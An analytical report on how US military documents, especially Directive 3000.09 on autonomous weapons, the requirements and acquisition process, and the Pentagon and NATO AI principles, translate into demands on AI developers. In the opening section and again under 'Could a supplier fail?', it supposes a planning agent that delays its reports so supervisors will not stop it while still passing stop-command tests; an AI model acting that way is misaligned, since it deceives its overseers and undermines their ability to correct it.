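# How military doctrine shapes the AI behavior that armed forces demand from developers

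## How military documents turn into demands on AI developers

Military doctrine is officially approved guidance on how a force fights, which commanders apply with judgment. Armed forces also publish concepts of future war, orders to their own staffs, strategies and statements of ethical principle, and outsiders often call all of these doctrine. Some of these documents have dealt with artificial intelligence for more than a decade, mostly with who decides on the use of force when software does part of the work. A company that develops AI for an armed force usually works from a specification, a contract and a test plan rather than from any of these documents. Officials write those three under time and budget pressure, and they may leave out the language about human control.

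### Autonomy, override, predictability and alignment

Autonomy is what a system may do alone, so it makes little sense to ask how autonomous a system is without naming the task. An underwater vehicle, for example, might choose its own search path across a minefield but leave a dive team to decide which mines to blow up.

Override is the ability of an authorized person to stop, correct or take over a system while it runs. For example, an operator overrides an armed drone if she presses "abort" as it descends on a truck and it climbs away. If the drone has lost its radio link, her command can't reach it and she can't override it.

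A system is predictable to the extent that trained users and testers can tell in advance what it will do in given conditions. A self-driving supply truck that halts whenever it loses satellite positioning is predictable in that respect, even when halting is the wrong thing to do, such as on a road under fire.

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, use the term "alignment property" for a trait that makes a system do what its legitimate principals (the people entitled to direct it) intend. Accepting correction and reporting honestly are two such traits. These properties overlap only partly with override. An override consists of a channel, a command and a person with the authority to send it, whereas accepting correction is a disposition of the system that receives the command. For example, a planning agent (software that carries out long tasks by itself)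 could have a working stop command, but its training could have rewarded finished tasks so heavily that it delays the reports that would lead a supervisor to stop it. Such an agent would have an override but lack the alignment property, and testing the stop command would not reveal the problem.

### Who signs what, and whom it binds

The table gives the American pattern. Other countries and NATO publish papers of similar kinds under different signatures.

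| Kind of document | Who signs it | Whom it binds | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, or officers under the Chairman | Commanders and their staffs | As official advice |
| Operating concept | Usually a service chief or the Joint Staff | Nobody directly | As an argument for new forces and equipment |
| Policy directive | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary | Every part of the department it covers | As an order, until someone cancels or replaces it |
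| Strategy memorandum | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary | The offices it addresses | As an order, often with deadlines |
| Ethical principles | The Secretary, in the case of the Pentagon's 2020 principles | The department, mostly through later policy | As aims that need further orders to take effect |

*DoW Issuances Program* (2026) is an instruction on how the Pentagon, which took the name Department of War in late 2025, makes its own policy. It limits directives to twelve pages, except for the charters of offices, and bars them from containing procedures. Instructions, which senior officials such as the under secretaries sign, and manuals, which give the detailed steps, rank below directives. All of these bind the department's own components. To direct the public, which includes companies, the department has to go through the Code of Federal Regulations, the published rulebook of US agencies.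 Directive 3000.09, the US directive on autonomy in weapon systems, therefore binds the officials who buy a weapon, and affects the company that builds it only through what those officials write.

The Department of War allows 160 working days to review and publish a new directive or instruction, not counting the time to draft it. A secretary can set policy by memorandum without any of those steps, so memoranda suit a secretary who wants to act quickly.

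Doctrine is less binding than its reputation suggests. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home*, joint doctrine has counted as official advice since 2019, with the commander's judgment "paramount in all situations". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025), the manual for doctrine writers, bases doctrine on "extant capabilities", meaning what the force already has, though a revision in November 2025 added room for chapters on the future. A new subject may first appear in a joint doctrine note, a stopgap with no authority. According to a Joint Chiefs of Staff note explaining the difference between policy and doctrine, policy can create a requirement for new capabilities, but doctrine cannot.

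Doctrine in the strict sense is therefore an unlikely source of demands on AI developers, most of which come from concepts, directives and memoranda. But it can shape those demands indirectly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff maintain the Universal Joint Task List, a list of approved military tasks that staffs use for planning, training and requirements. Each task cites a doctrine publication as its main source, so how doctrine describes a task can influence what a buyer later asks a machine to do.

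### "Shall", "will" and "should"

A sentence's binding force often depends on its verb. As a rule of thumb, the Joint Chiefs of Staff say that if only words like "shall" and "must" will work, the gap is in policy, and policy should come before doctrine. Their template for new doctrine therefore instructs writers to "minimize use of directive terms such as must, shall, and will".

The word "will" is easy to misread because its meaning depends on the type of document. In a Pentagon directive or memorandum, "will" after the name of an office is a command. In American military specifications, "shall" marks a binding provision, "will" states what the government itself intends to do, and "should" and "may" mark nonbinding provisions. For example, in a directive, "operators will have the means to stop the system" is an order to officials. If a drafter copies that sentence into a specification, it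 becomes a statement of the government's intentions and does not bind the supplier.

### From concept to requirement

In the formal process, a concept describes a future fight. Staffs compare it with the force they have and record a capability gap, which is something the force would need for that fight but lacks. A requirement states what a system must do to close the gap. A solicitation then invites companies to bid, and a contract sets out what the winner must deliver. Trials check whether the winner delivered it, and an official decides whether to field the result.

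Wording about human control can be lost early, when staffs turn a concept into a list of capability gaps. Suppose a concept describes uncrewed aircraft that find mobile missile launchers at machine speed while commanders keep control of every strike. Staffs might derive from it the gap that the force cannot locate a mobile launcher within ten minutes. That gap omits commanders' control because a gap records what the force cannot do, and commanders already control strikes. The wording returns only if the person who writes the requirement adds it back, most likely because of a policy directive.

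Until 2025, the services drafted requirements and submitted them to the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), where the Joint Requirements Oversight Council validated them. The council is a panel of the services' second-ranking officers under the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. In a memorandum of 20 August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered an end to JCIDS. The order returned control of requirements to the services after 22 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*.

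The Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a version of the order dated 7 November 2025, sets out the replacement. The council stops validating the services' documents as far as the law permits. Instead, it produces a ranked annual list of "Key Operational Problems" drawn from the National Defense Strategy, the Joint Warfighting Concept and similar guidance, so a published concept can still formally influence the list. In each budget cycle, a new Requirements and Resourcing Alignment Board, under the Vice Chairman and the Deputy Secretary, picks problems from the list and recommends money for them. Beginning with the 2027 budget, budget officials set aside this money in a Joint Acceleration Reserve. A Mission Engineering and Integration Activity takes the problems to industry and runs experiments on possible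 solutions.

Little joint review remains. A document counts as a joint requirement only if the Vice Chairman signs a memorandum citing the legal basis for treating it as one, and the Joint Staff then has 15 days and a single round of comments to settle it. The alignment board can change or end one service's requirement, but only by exception. The services control everything else and have begun to write their own rules. The U.S. Air Force's *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process* (2026), issued by its headquarters on 10 July 2026, cites the August order and a January 2026 joint manual for what is now called the Joint Force Requirements Process.

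In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025), one service official expressed a general worry about the change, asking, "Are we moving faster in the right direction?" The change could weaken or strengthen the language on AI. With no council checking each document, the Army and the Navy can ask for different kinds of stop command in similar machines, unless a directive that binds both prevents it. The Department of War also wants the services to give buyers more freedom to trade performance for speed or cost. A stop command that still works under jamming adds weight and expense, so a buyer could accept a weaker one unless a firmer rule protects it. But companies now see the problem before anyone has written a requirement, which gives a developer with a good answer on control a chance to get it into the text. A developer who wants the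 text to leave control out has the same chance.

### From solicitation to fielding

Armed forces present their requirements to developers in a solicitation, and specification writers have a standing reason to keep it short. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-961E*, the standard for writing specifications, warns against undue restriction, pointing out that a specification sets limits and so excludes products outside them. Each clause on human control may therefore exclude a bidder.

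Requirements can also be lost through references. Under *MIL-STD-961D*, an older edition of the Department of Defense standard, only first-tier references bind a contractor, meaning documents cited in the specification itself. If a specification cites a service manual that in turn cites Directive 3000.09, the manual binds the supplier but the directive's text does not. The standard's remedy is to copy any critical requirement directly into the specification, but this depends on someone remembering to do it.

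Sean Courtney, a US Navy lieutenant, argues in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026) that orders from the top set deadlines and products but leave out the guidance a service needs to carry them out. The Air Force has a careful guide to buying AI, written with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but it is informal, and program offices, the teams that run each purchase, follow it unevenly. The Army tends to buy AI as part of something else. The office responsible for a combat vehicle will usually manage a targeting aid for that vehicle, so the vehicle's program shapes the contract and the test plan, and no one is clearly responsible for language specific to AI.

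A contract may call for a "reliable" classifier, and testers then have to decide how many trials to run, in what weather and against what attempts at deception. The Pentagon's test manual for AI-enabled systems, Manual 5000.101, requires government test data that are independent of the contractor's training data, so that a model cannot pass because it was trained on the test data. Testers are also moving toward the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a stated range of uses. Courtney found no joint standard for how much evidence is enough. Each service sets its own sample sizes and thresholds. In practice, the threshold determines what "reliable" means in the contract, so the meaning can differ between services. If the Air Force certified an AI system that predicts engine failures and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines,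 the Navy's testers would start afresh and would have no duty to read the Air Force's assurance case.

Officials can still drop requirements when they decide whether to field a system. Software needs an authorization to operate before it may run on a military network, and by Courtney's account that routinely takes three to six months or longer. In his AI strategy memorandum of January 2026, the Secretary asks for new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. To shorten the process, the memorandum sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with power to waive requirements that do not come from statute. Much of the American language on human control rests on policy rather than statute, so the board appears to have the power to waive it, though that does not mean it ever would.

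### Shorter routes

Many AI purchases skip most of these steps. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, advised contractors to expect more use of flexible instruments. One such instrument is the other transaction agreement, a contract outside the ordinary procurement rules that the Pentagon uses heavily for prototypes. Another is the commercial solutions opening, in which the department describes a problem and companies propose products or ideas. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the forces, starts from what industry has already built and helps program offices adopt it.

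The developer of a commercial AI model has settled most of its behavior before the military becomes a customer. There may be no military specification, only a service contract and the developer's usage policy, which sets the conditions under which customers may use the product. Under that policy, the armed force must follow rules written by its supplier, which reverses the usual arrangement, where the supplier must meet the buyer's specification.

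The Pentagon uses an "any lawful use" clause, a contract term that lets the military use an AI service for every purpose the law allows. Holland & Knight expected the clause to conflict with developers' ordinary safety guardrails, and suggested that some companies might have to consider separate product lines for military and civilian customers. If companies created separate products, the clause would have changed what they build even though it doesn't describe how an AI system should behave.

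### Could a supplier fail?

The words in a military document bind a developer only if a supplier could fail a contract for not meeting them. This test applies equally to an American directive, a NATO principle, a British rule and a Chinese tender.

No supplier could fail a hypothetical requirement that "the system should support appropriate levels of human judgment", because the central phrase of US policy, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no fixed definition and "should" is not binding. A testable requirement might read "The system shall break off its attack within two seconds of an operator's stop command, in at least 99 of 100 trials", which specifies an action, a time limit and a success rate. A supplier whose drone takes four seconds would fail this requirement, provided that it is in the contract or in a document the contract cites directly, and that somebody runs the trials.

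The question sets a strict standard, and wording that falls short of it can still affect developers. A company may lose a competition because its model updates come too slowly for the buyer, without breaching anything. A developer may also build in a stop command because it expects the next contract to require one. Passing a test also leaves some behavior unchecked. The two-second clause covers override and a little of predictability, but not whether an agent delays its reports to avoid being stopped. A supplier could deliver an agent that does this, pass all hundred trials and collect full payment.

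## The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both of its crew. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado appeared on their display as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at them. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, they sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired, as their self-defense rules allowed. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister reporting to Parliament, listed the failure of the Tornado's identification equipment among several contributing causes.

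Patriot also shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in the same campaign, and three people died in the two incidents. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements. SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets. But a Patriot crew approved and launched the missile at the Tornado because of a wrong symbol, so a rule that a human must approve every shot would not have saved the aircraft.

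The Pentagon issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, nine years later. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) does not mention Patriot, but its stated purpose is to reduce failures that lead to "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or things that nobody meant to attack. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it in January 2023. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, and Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote it, are two of the best guides to the text, though neither is a neutral judge of it.

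### Three categories of weapon

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further operator intervention. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system does the same, but its operator can step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended" to attack only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

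In a semi-autonomous weapon system, the machine may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon to them, provided that the operator decides which targets to attack. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that find and lock on to a target by themselves after launch. These count as semi-autonomous because crews use tactics that make it likely that only the intended target is in view when the missile's seeker switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on crew tactics, which a developer can't build into the missile.

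Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends more on intent than on ability. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can recognize and track targets and coordinate with one another. Anduril has marketed them as needing only an operator who watches and can intervene, but in a 2023 interview its chief executive described an operator who must approve each attack. The same hardware could count as autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on how its owner sets it up and uses it. The 2023 directive addresses part of this problem, since a weapon with any mode in which it is meant to work autonomously no longer qualifies for the semi-autonomous exemption from review.

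The 2012 version used the phrase "specific target group" without defining it. The 2023 version defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes general classes and types of target. A drone sent to attack a tank column that an operator has just seen on a certain road is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to attack any tank of a given model is autonomous. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) called this the most significant clarification in the new text, because it bears directly on what an autonomous weapon is.

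Just Security treats the exclusion of broad classes as only implied by the examples, but the definition states it outright. Just Security's point about time is stronger. Suppose a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The definition doesn't settle whether the drones may then search for single tanks nearby that probably belonged to the formation, because it sets no limit on how old a selection may be or how far a group may scatter. A developer could program the swarm to break off when it loses the original vehicles, or to search for similar ones, and could plausibly call either design semi-autonomous.

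The 2023 version also redefined "target selection". It used to mean the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, and it now means the "identification" of a target for engagement. A determination is a decision, whereas image-recognition software routinely identifies things. Since semi-autonomous weapons may identify potential targets, the new wording blurs a distinction that the old wording kept fairly clear.

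### What the directive requires of a design

The first four rows of the table apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons alike.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | Designs "shall" leave commanders and operators appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force | The same, with "will" in place of "shall" |
| Time and area | The weapon finishes an attack within a time that fits the commander's and operator's intentions, or else ends it or seeks human input | Adds geographic area and other environmental and operational limits, with the same fallback |
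| Interface | Trained operators can readily understand it, and it gives "traceable" feedback on the system's status | The feedback is "transparent", and the interface might, for example, show which actions fall to the operator and which to the system |
| Switching on and off | Trained operators have clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | The same, plus the Pentagon's 2020 principle that it can disengage or deactivate AI that behaves in unintended ways |
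| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not attack targets that no authorized operator selected beforehand | No equivalent clause |

Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objected that "will" is weaker than "shall". A Pentagon official replied that the department's style guide had required the change. The official's position is more convincing, because "will" is a command in a Pentagon directive.

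Human Rights Watch's other complaint, that neither version of the clause explains what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who decides, is harder to answer. The policy partly settles who decides: senior officials do for the weapons they review, and the service that buys the weapon does for the rest. Just Security notes that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations said the vagueness about the level of judgment was deliberate, because the right level varies with the circumstances. Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", but Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, replied that this phrase implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons have. That is a fair defense of the policy, but it doesn't give engineers a standard to design to.

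The clause on time and area is more useful to an engineer. Scharre reads it as ruling out autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. A buyer could therefore require a drone to attack only inside a five-kilometer square and for no more than 20 minutes, and testers could check both limits. On reaching a limit, the weapon would have to end the attack or obtain more operator input, so one that had lost its radio link would have to end the attack. However, the limits only have to match what commanders and operators intend, and they could intend a very large area.

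The directive sets no response time for a deactivation command, and it doesn't require a link that survives jamming or that every weapon accept commands after launch. Horowitz describes a future air-to-air missile that finds its target with image-recognition software and can't be overruled after launch. He considers it consistent with the directive. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that the Pentagon can disengage or deactivate AI that shows unintended behavior. The principle might be satisfied if the department can withdraw the whole stock of missiles after one goes astray, but the text doesn't settle this. Only the operator-supervised category includes the ability to stop an attack in its definition.

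The 2012 clause on lost communications was the closest either version came to a pass-or-fail requirement, because a tester could cut the link and see whether the drone attacked anything that no operator had chosen. The 2023 version has no sentence about what an armed drone may do when its link fails. Developers have to infer a similar restriction, since a drone designed to pick its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode and so generally needs senior review. The practical loss may be small, because the 2012 rules also allowed such a drone to go ahead with senior approval. Neither version settles whether a drone that loses its link should fly home, circle or carry on with an attack that an operator has already ordered.

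The 2023 version also dropped several uses of the word "control". The 2012 text aimed to prevent failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system", sometimes adding "to unauthorized parties". The new text refers instead to unauthorized parties "interfering" with the system. The Pentagon official told Human Rights Watch and other groups that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". The directive now has no specific phrase for a weapon that escapes its operators' control with no enemy involved, a possibility that worries some AI researchers, though its broad definition of "failure" still covers such a case.

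Human Rights Watch also worried that a new definition of "unintended engagement" would leave out incidental harm to civilians, because it covers force used "against" unintended targets, while the old one covered force "resulting in damage" to them. The worry seems overstated, since both definitions also include unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

A requirement added in 2023 directly affects companies that build neural networks. Hardware and software must have "appropriate" technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain. Scharre connects this to deep learning, whose systems are often hard to explain and whose rapid growth began in 2012, the year of the first directive. The word "appropriate" again leaves open how much explanation is required.

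### Testing

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through verification and validation, which check that the makers built it correctly and that it does what its users need. It must also pass developmental tests, which engineers use to find faults, and operational tests, in which ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions. Since 2023 the directive has made clear that these requirements apply however the department buys the weapon, including through a fast prototype contract.

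Under the 2012 version, these measures would "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries, while under the 2023 version they provide "sufficient confidence" of it, which Scharre calls a softer requirement. Human Rights Watch counted six uses of the new phrase, though "ensure" remains in the opening lines of the testing section. "Sufficient confidence" is more accurate, because no finite set of trials could ensure good behavior, but someone has to decide how much confidence is sufficient. The directive assigns part of that decision to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who oversees the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

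The directive also defines "minimizing" failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. Under this definition, minimizing failure does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging. A developer whose drone refuses every doubtful target therefore could not defend the design by pointing to its low error rate.

Testers have to analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is behavior that nobody designed and that appears only in complicated conditions. They also have to watch for new "operating states". A drone might have one state for searching, another for tracking and a third for attacking, and a "state transition matrix" records which states can lead to which others. This approach suits software whose designers wrote out its modes in advance, but it fits a large neural network less well, because much of the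 network's behavior comes from training and doesn't divide into states that a tester could list.

The two versions require different testing after a software update. In 2012, testers had to run a regression test, which checks whether a change has broken something that used to work, and had to test each new operating state. The 2023 text lets them use the best methods available and requires the extra tests for new states only as directed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief tester. Scharre welcomes the choice of methods because the technology moves so fast. But more now depends on one official's decisions.

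For systems that use AI, there must also be evidence that engineers can quickly reprogram them on new data. For weapons that go to senior review, testers must show before fielding that engineers can do this fast enough to correct unintended behavior in good time. The requirement covers corrections by engineers between missions, but not how the system responds to an operator who tries to correct it during an attack.

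The directive also orders officials to turn its policies into requirements that suppliers can meet. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that don't use AI. The Under Secretary must also work with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to write testable requirements that put the department's AI principles into practice. The department evidently recognized that the directive's own wording was too general for a contract, so developers can expect the binding detail to appear in those later documents.

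### The senior review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. In a large program, formal development starts at the decision point known as Milestone B.

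At the first review, the officials check that the design leaves room for appropriate human judgment when the force uses the weapon as expected, and that it keeps attacks within the intended time and area. Since 2023, the design must also account for risks to people and things that are not targets. The officials also examine safeguards against failure and tampering, plans for testing and for following the AI principles, and a preliminary legal review.

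Doctrine in the strict sense enters the process at the second review, when the officials must verify that the combination of the weapon's capabilities, interface, training, tactics and doctrine has been shown to let operators exercise appropriate judgment. A weapon with modest built-in controls could pass if its doctrine and training made up for their limits. A service can therefore meet part of the standard by writing rules for its own troops, and the developer does not have to build that part into the weapon.

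Horowitz describes the reviews as a simple checklist, drawn from existing rules, that any sound weapon should be able to meet. He also stresses, correctly, that research, experiments and prototyping need no approval, but the directive's glossary defines "fielding" as putting a weapon into operational use under any purchasing arrangement, including prototyping efforts. A company that sends twenty prototype drones to a test range therefore needs no senior approval, but a commander who takes the same drones to war may well need it.

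A changed weapon can need a second round of review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Scharre calls this addition particularly consequential. It could matter most to machine learning suppliers, who may retrain a model every few weeks. The directive does not define how much difference is substantial, so a supplier has good reason to seek broad initial approval and keep later updates within it.

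The 2023 version also made the review process easier to follow. It created an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to advise on whether a weapon needs review, named the office that receives requests, and added a flowchart. Officials who decide that a weapon is exempt must now document the decision. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that he took these changes as a green light for program managers, who could now see which requirements they had to meet. The directive still refers officials to the manual for JCIDS, a requirements process that the Pentagon ended in 2025.

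### What falls outside

The directive does not cover cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or systems that are not weapons. An AI agent that breaks into enemy computers therefore needs no approval under Directive 3000.09, even if it chooses its own targets. Software that recommends targets to a commander is also exempt if the department does not treat it as a weapon system, though some critics want to extend the definition to cover it. For now, the directive, the best-known US policy on military autonomy, may not apply to a language model that a company sells for planning or intelligence work.

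Other weapons have to meet the design and testing rules but skip the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are the largest such group. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming, are also exempt from the review, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. One example of these defensive weapons is Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly but can switch it to an automatic mode when too many threats arrive at once. Weapons in this defensive group may select only "materiel" (equipment) as targets. The 2012 text excluded humans as targets, which had the same effect.

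The 2023 revision widened the defensive exemption. Under the old text, Scharre explains, the exempt weapon had to be in the same place as people, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The new text allows "networked defense", in which the supervisor may be somewhere else. Breaking Defense pointed out that if the network fails, such a weapon may still fire with nobody on site or able to see what it is doing. An "operator-supervised" weapon then has no effective supervisor, and the definition doesn't specify what the weapon should do.

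The second change exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, without the condition that the attack be time-critical or overwhelming. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that much depends on the word "defending". In his example, a robot dog carrying supplies through enemy territory could come under attack, so a service could give it an autonomous cannon without senior approval, and the robot could then fight a tank formation it happened to meet. Tanks count as equipment, although they usually have people in them. The example stretches the text, but the wording doesn't clearly rule it out.

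### Waivers and the duty to tell Congress

The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 text listed the three reviewing officials who could request a waiver, joining their titles with "and". The 2023 text uses "or", which Scharre takes to mean that any one of them can now request a waiver without the others' agreement.

The 2012 waiver also excluded the legal review, which had to go ahead however urgent the need. The 2023 waiver covers every requirement in the review section, including its legal checks. A separate paragraph of the directive limits the effect of this change, because it still orders the services to conduct legal reviews and the waiver doesn't cover it. The waiver doesn't cover the design clauses or the testing duties either, so a weapon fielded under it must still allow for appropriate human judgment and undergo testing, although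 the three senior officials would not check that it met these requirements.

Congress has since added a reporting duty. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, whose text appears in AGORA, requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon or technology and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. Congress learns of a waiver only after the fact and has no vote on it. Exempt weapons need no waiver, so the duty doesn't cover them. But it does apply to "any successor directive", so rewriting 3000.09 wouldn't end it.

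### Has any weapon gone through the review?

The public evidence suggests that no weapon had gone through the senior review by 2022. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it. Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, confirmed in 2022 that no part of the department had triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022). The department became less forthcoming in January 2023, when an official at a briefing for campaign groups declined to comment on individual weapons. It is not publicly known whether any weapon has gone through the review since then.

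Breaking Defense saw two possible explanations for the 2019 statement. Either no program had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or the department had waived the review for those that did. Horowitz and Scharre, who both worked on the directive, suggest others. Horowitz writes that many insiders wrongly believed the policy banned autonomous weapons, and Scharre recalls that the 2012 text didn't make clear how to start a review or whom to ask. A program manager who believed in a ban, or didn't know how to get a review, would probably have kept an operator's approval in the design so that the weapon still counted as semi-autonomous. The directive would then have shaped weapons without anyone using its main procedure. This is plausible but hard to test because there is no record of weapons that nobody proposed.

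### The "human in the loop"

A weapon has a human "in the loop" if a person must approve each attack, and a human "on the loop" if it attacks by itself while a person watches and can intervene. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, though many people, including senior officers, believe it does. The paper says Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for defenses against drones, was "simply wrong" when he said in February 2021 that under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle" to authorize an engagement.

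Neither version of the directive contains the phrase "human in the loop", and Horowitz says his colleagues left it out on purpose. The directive defines a class of weapons that attack without further intervention by an operator and sets out how officials may approve them. That procedure would be pointless if the directive required a person to approve each attack.

The directive requires human judgment, which Horowitz takes to mean an informed human decision before the use of force. He gives the example of a commander who sends an uncrewed aircraft to destroy enemy bombers in an active war zone, where it identifies and fires on them without further human approval. In his reading, the commander exercised judgment by authorizing the mission and remains accountable for the result. Human Rights Watch would find this inadequate, because the commander decided before anyone knew which aircraft the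 machine would encounter. The disagreement is about how long before an attack a decision can be made and still count as judgment over it. The directive does not specify this interval, although its limits on time and area prevent it from being indefinite.

In 2026, a Defense Department official repeated the old claim, telling NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This misdescribes the directive's text. The official may have meant, more loosely, that someone in the chain of command always authorizes an operation. Horowitz blames much of the confusion on people who switch between that sense and the narrower one about single attacks. But the official referred to a "human operator", and the directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon,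 which does not describe a general who approves a campaign.

The mistake can affect what companies build. A supplier who believes the official will add an approval step that the policy doesn't require, and may lose the contract to a rival who has read the text. Buyers are still free to insist on such a step, which may surprise a supplier who has read only the text. Under the directive, reviewers can decide that the appropriate level of judgment for a certain weapon is approval of every shot. Horowitz expects an autonomous tank to need a good deal of human oversight because ground combat is so varied. The explicit commitment to human involvement for nuclear weapons comes from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, not the directive, and concerns decisions by the President to start or end their use.

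### The update ordered in 2026

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to review and update the directive. As of 5 December 2026, the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version, though the Pentagon may have signed a new one without releasing it.

The order worried some Democrats in Congress. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that he feared the department would move too fast, and wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what the revision would take into account. Horowitz was less concerned, because he trusts the military to want weapons that work reliably. But the directive also protects human judgment, and a weapon that always hits what its software selects can still leave its commander little judgment over the selection. Just Security asked for narrower changes, including a tighter definition of specific target groups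 and a decision on how to classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an attack.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, an organization not anticipated in the 2023 text, to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the forces. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November calls for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the command's mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems at scale and adapt them quickly. Its planners want it to have powers to buy equipment much as a military service does.

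Directive 3000.09 would apply to the new command, as it does to every part of the department. But the directive lists the organizations that must design weapons to allow for human judgment, test them and submit them for review: the military departments, Special Operations Command, the defense agencies and the department's field activities. If Autonomous Warfare Command develops its own weapons, the department will have to add it to that list.

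## The Pentagon and NATO principles for military AI, and NATO's purchase of Maven

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, but much of the AI that armed forces buy sorts satellite images, drafts plans or predicts when an engine will fail. The Pentagon's main statement on how this wider range of AI should behave is a set of five ethical principles it adopted in February 2020. NATO adopted six principles in October 2021, with much of the same wording. In 2025 the alliance bought the Maven Smart System, an AI system for military headquarters, from the American company Palantir. That purchase can be used to check whether the principles are passed on to a supplier.

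### Five principles and six

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed the American principles after 15 months of consulting experts in industry, universities and government. According to the US Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, the principles apply to both combat and non-combat functions. NATO drew on its members' own approaches when writing its principles, and wanted a common baseline so that allied forces could use AI together.

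| Subject | Pentagon, 2020 | NATO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | No separate principle | Lawfulness: AI complies with national and international law |
| People | Responsible: staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI | Responsibility and accountability: the same judgment and care, with "clear human responsibility" |
| Bias | Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias | Bias mitigation: proactive steps to minimize it, in data sets as well |
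| Understanding | Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology well enough and can audit its methods and data | Explainability and traceability: AI is "appropriately understandable", and NATO or its members verify it |
| Testing | Reliable: AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and tests cover those uses throughout its life | Reliability: the same, with certification as one of the means |
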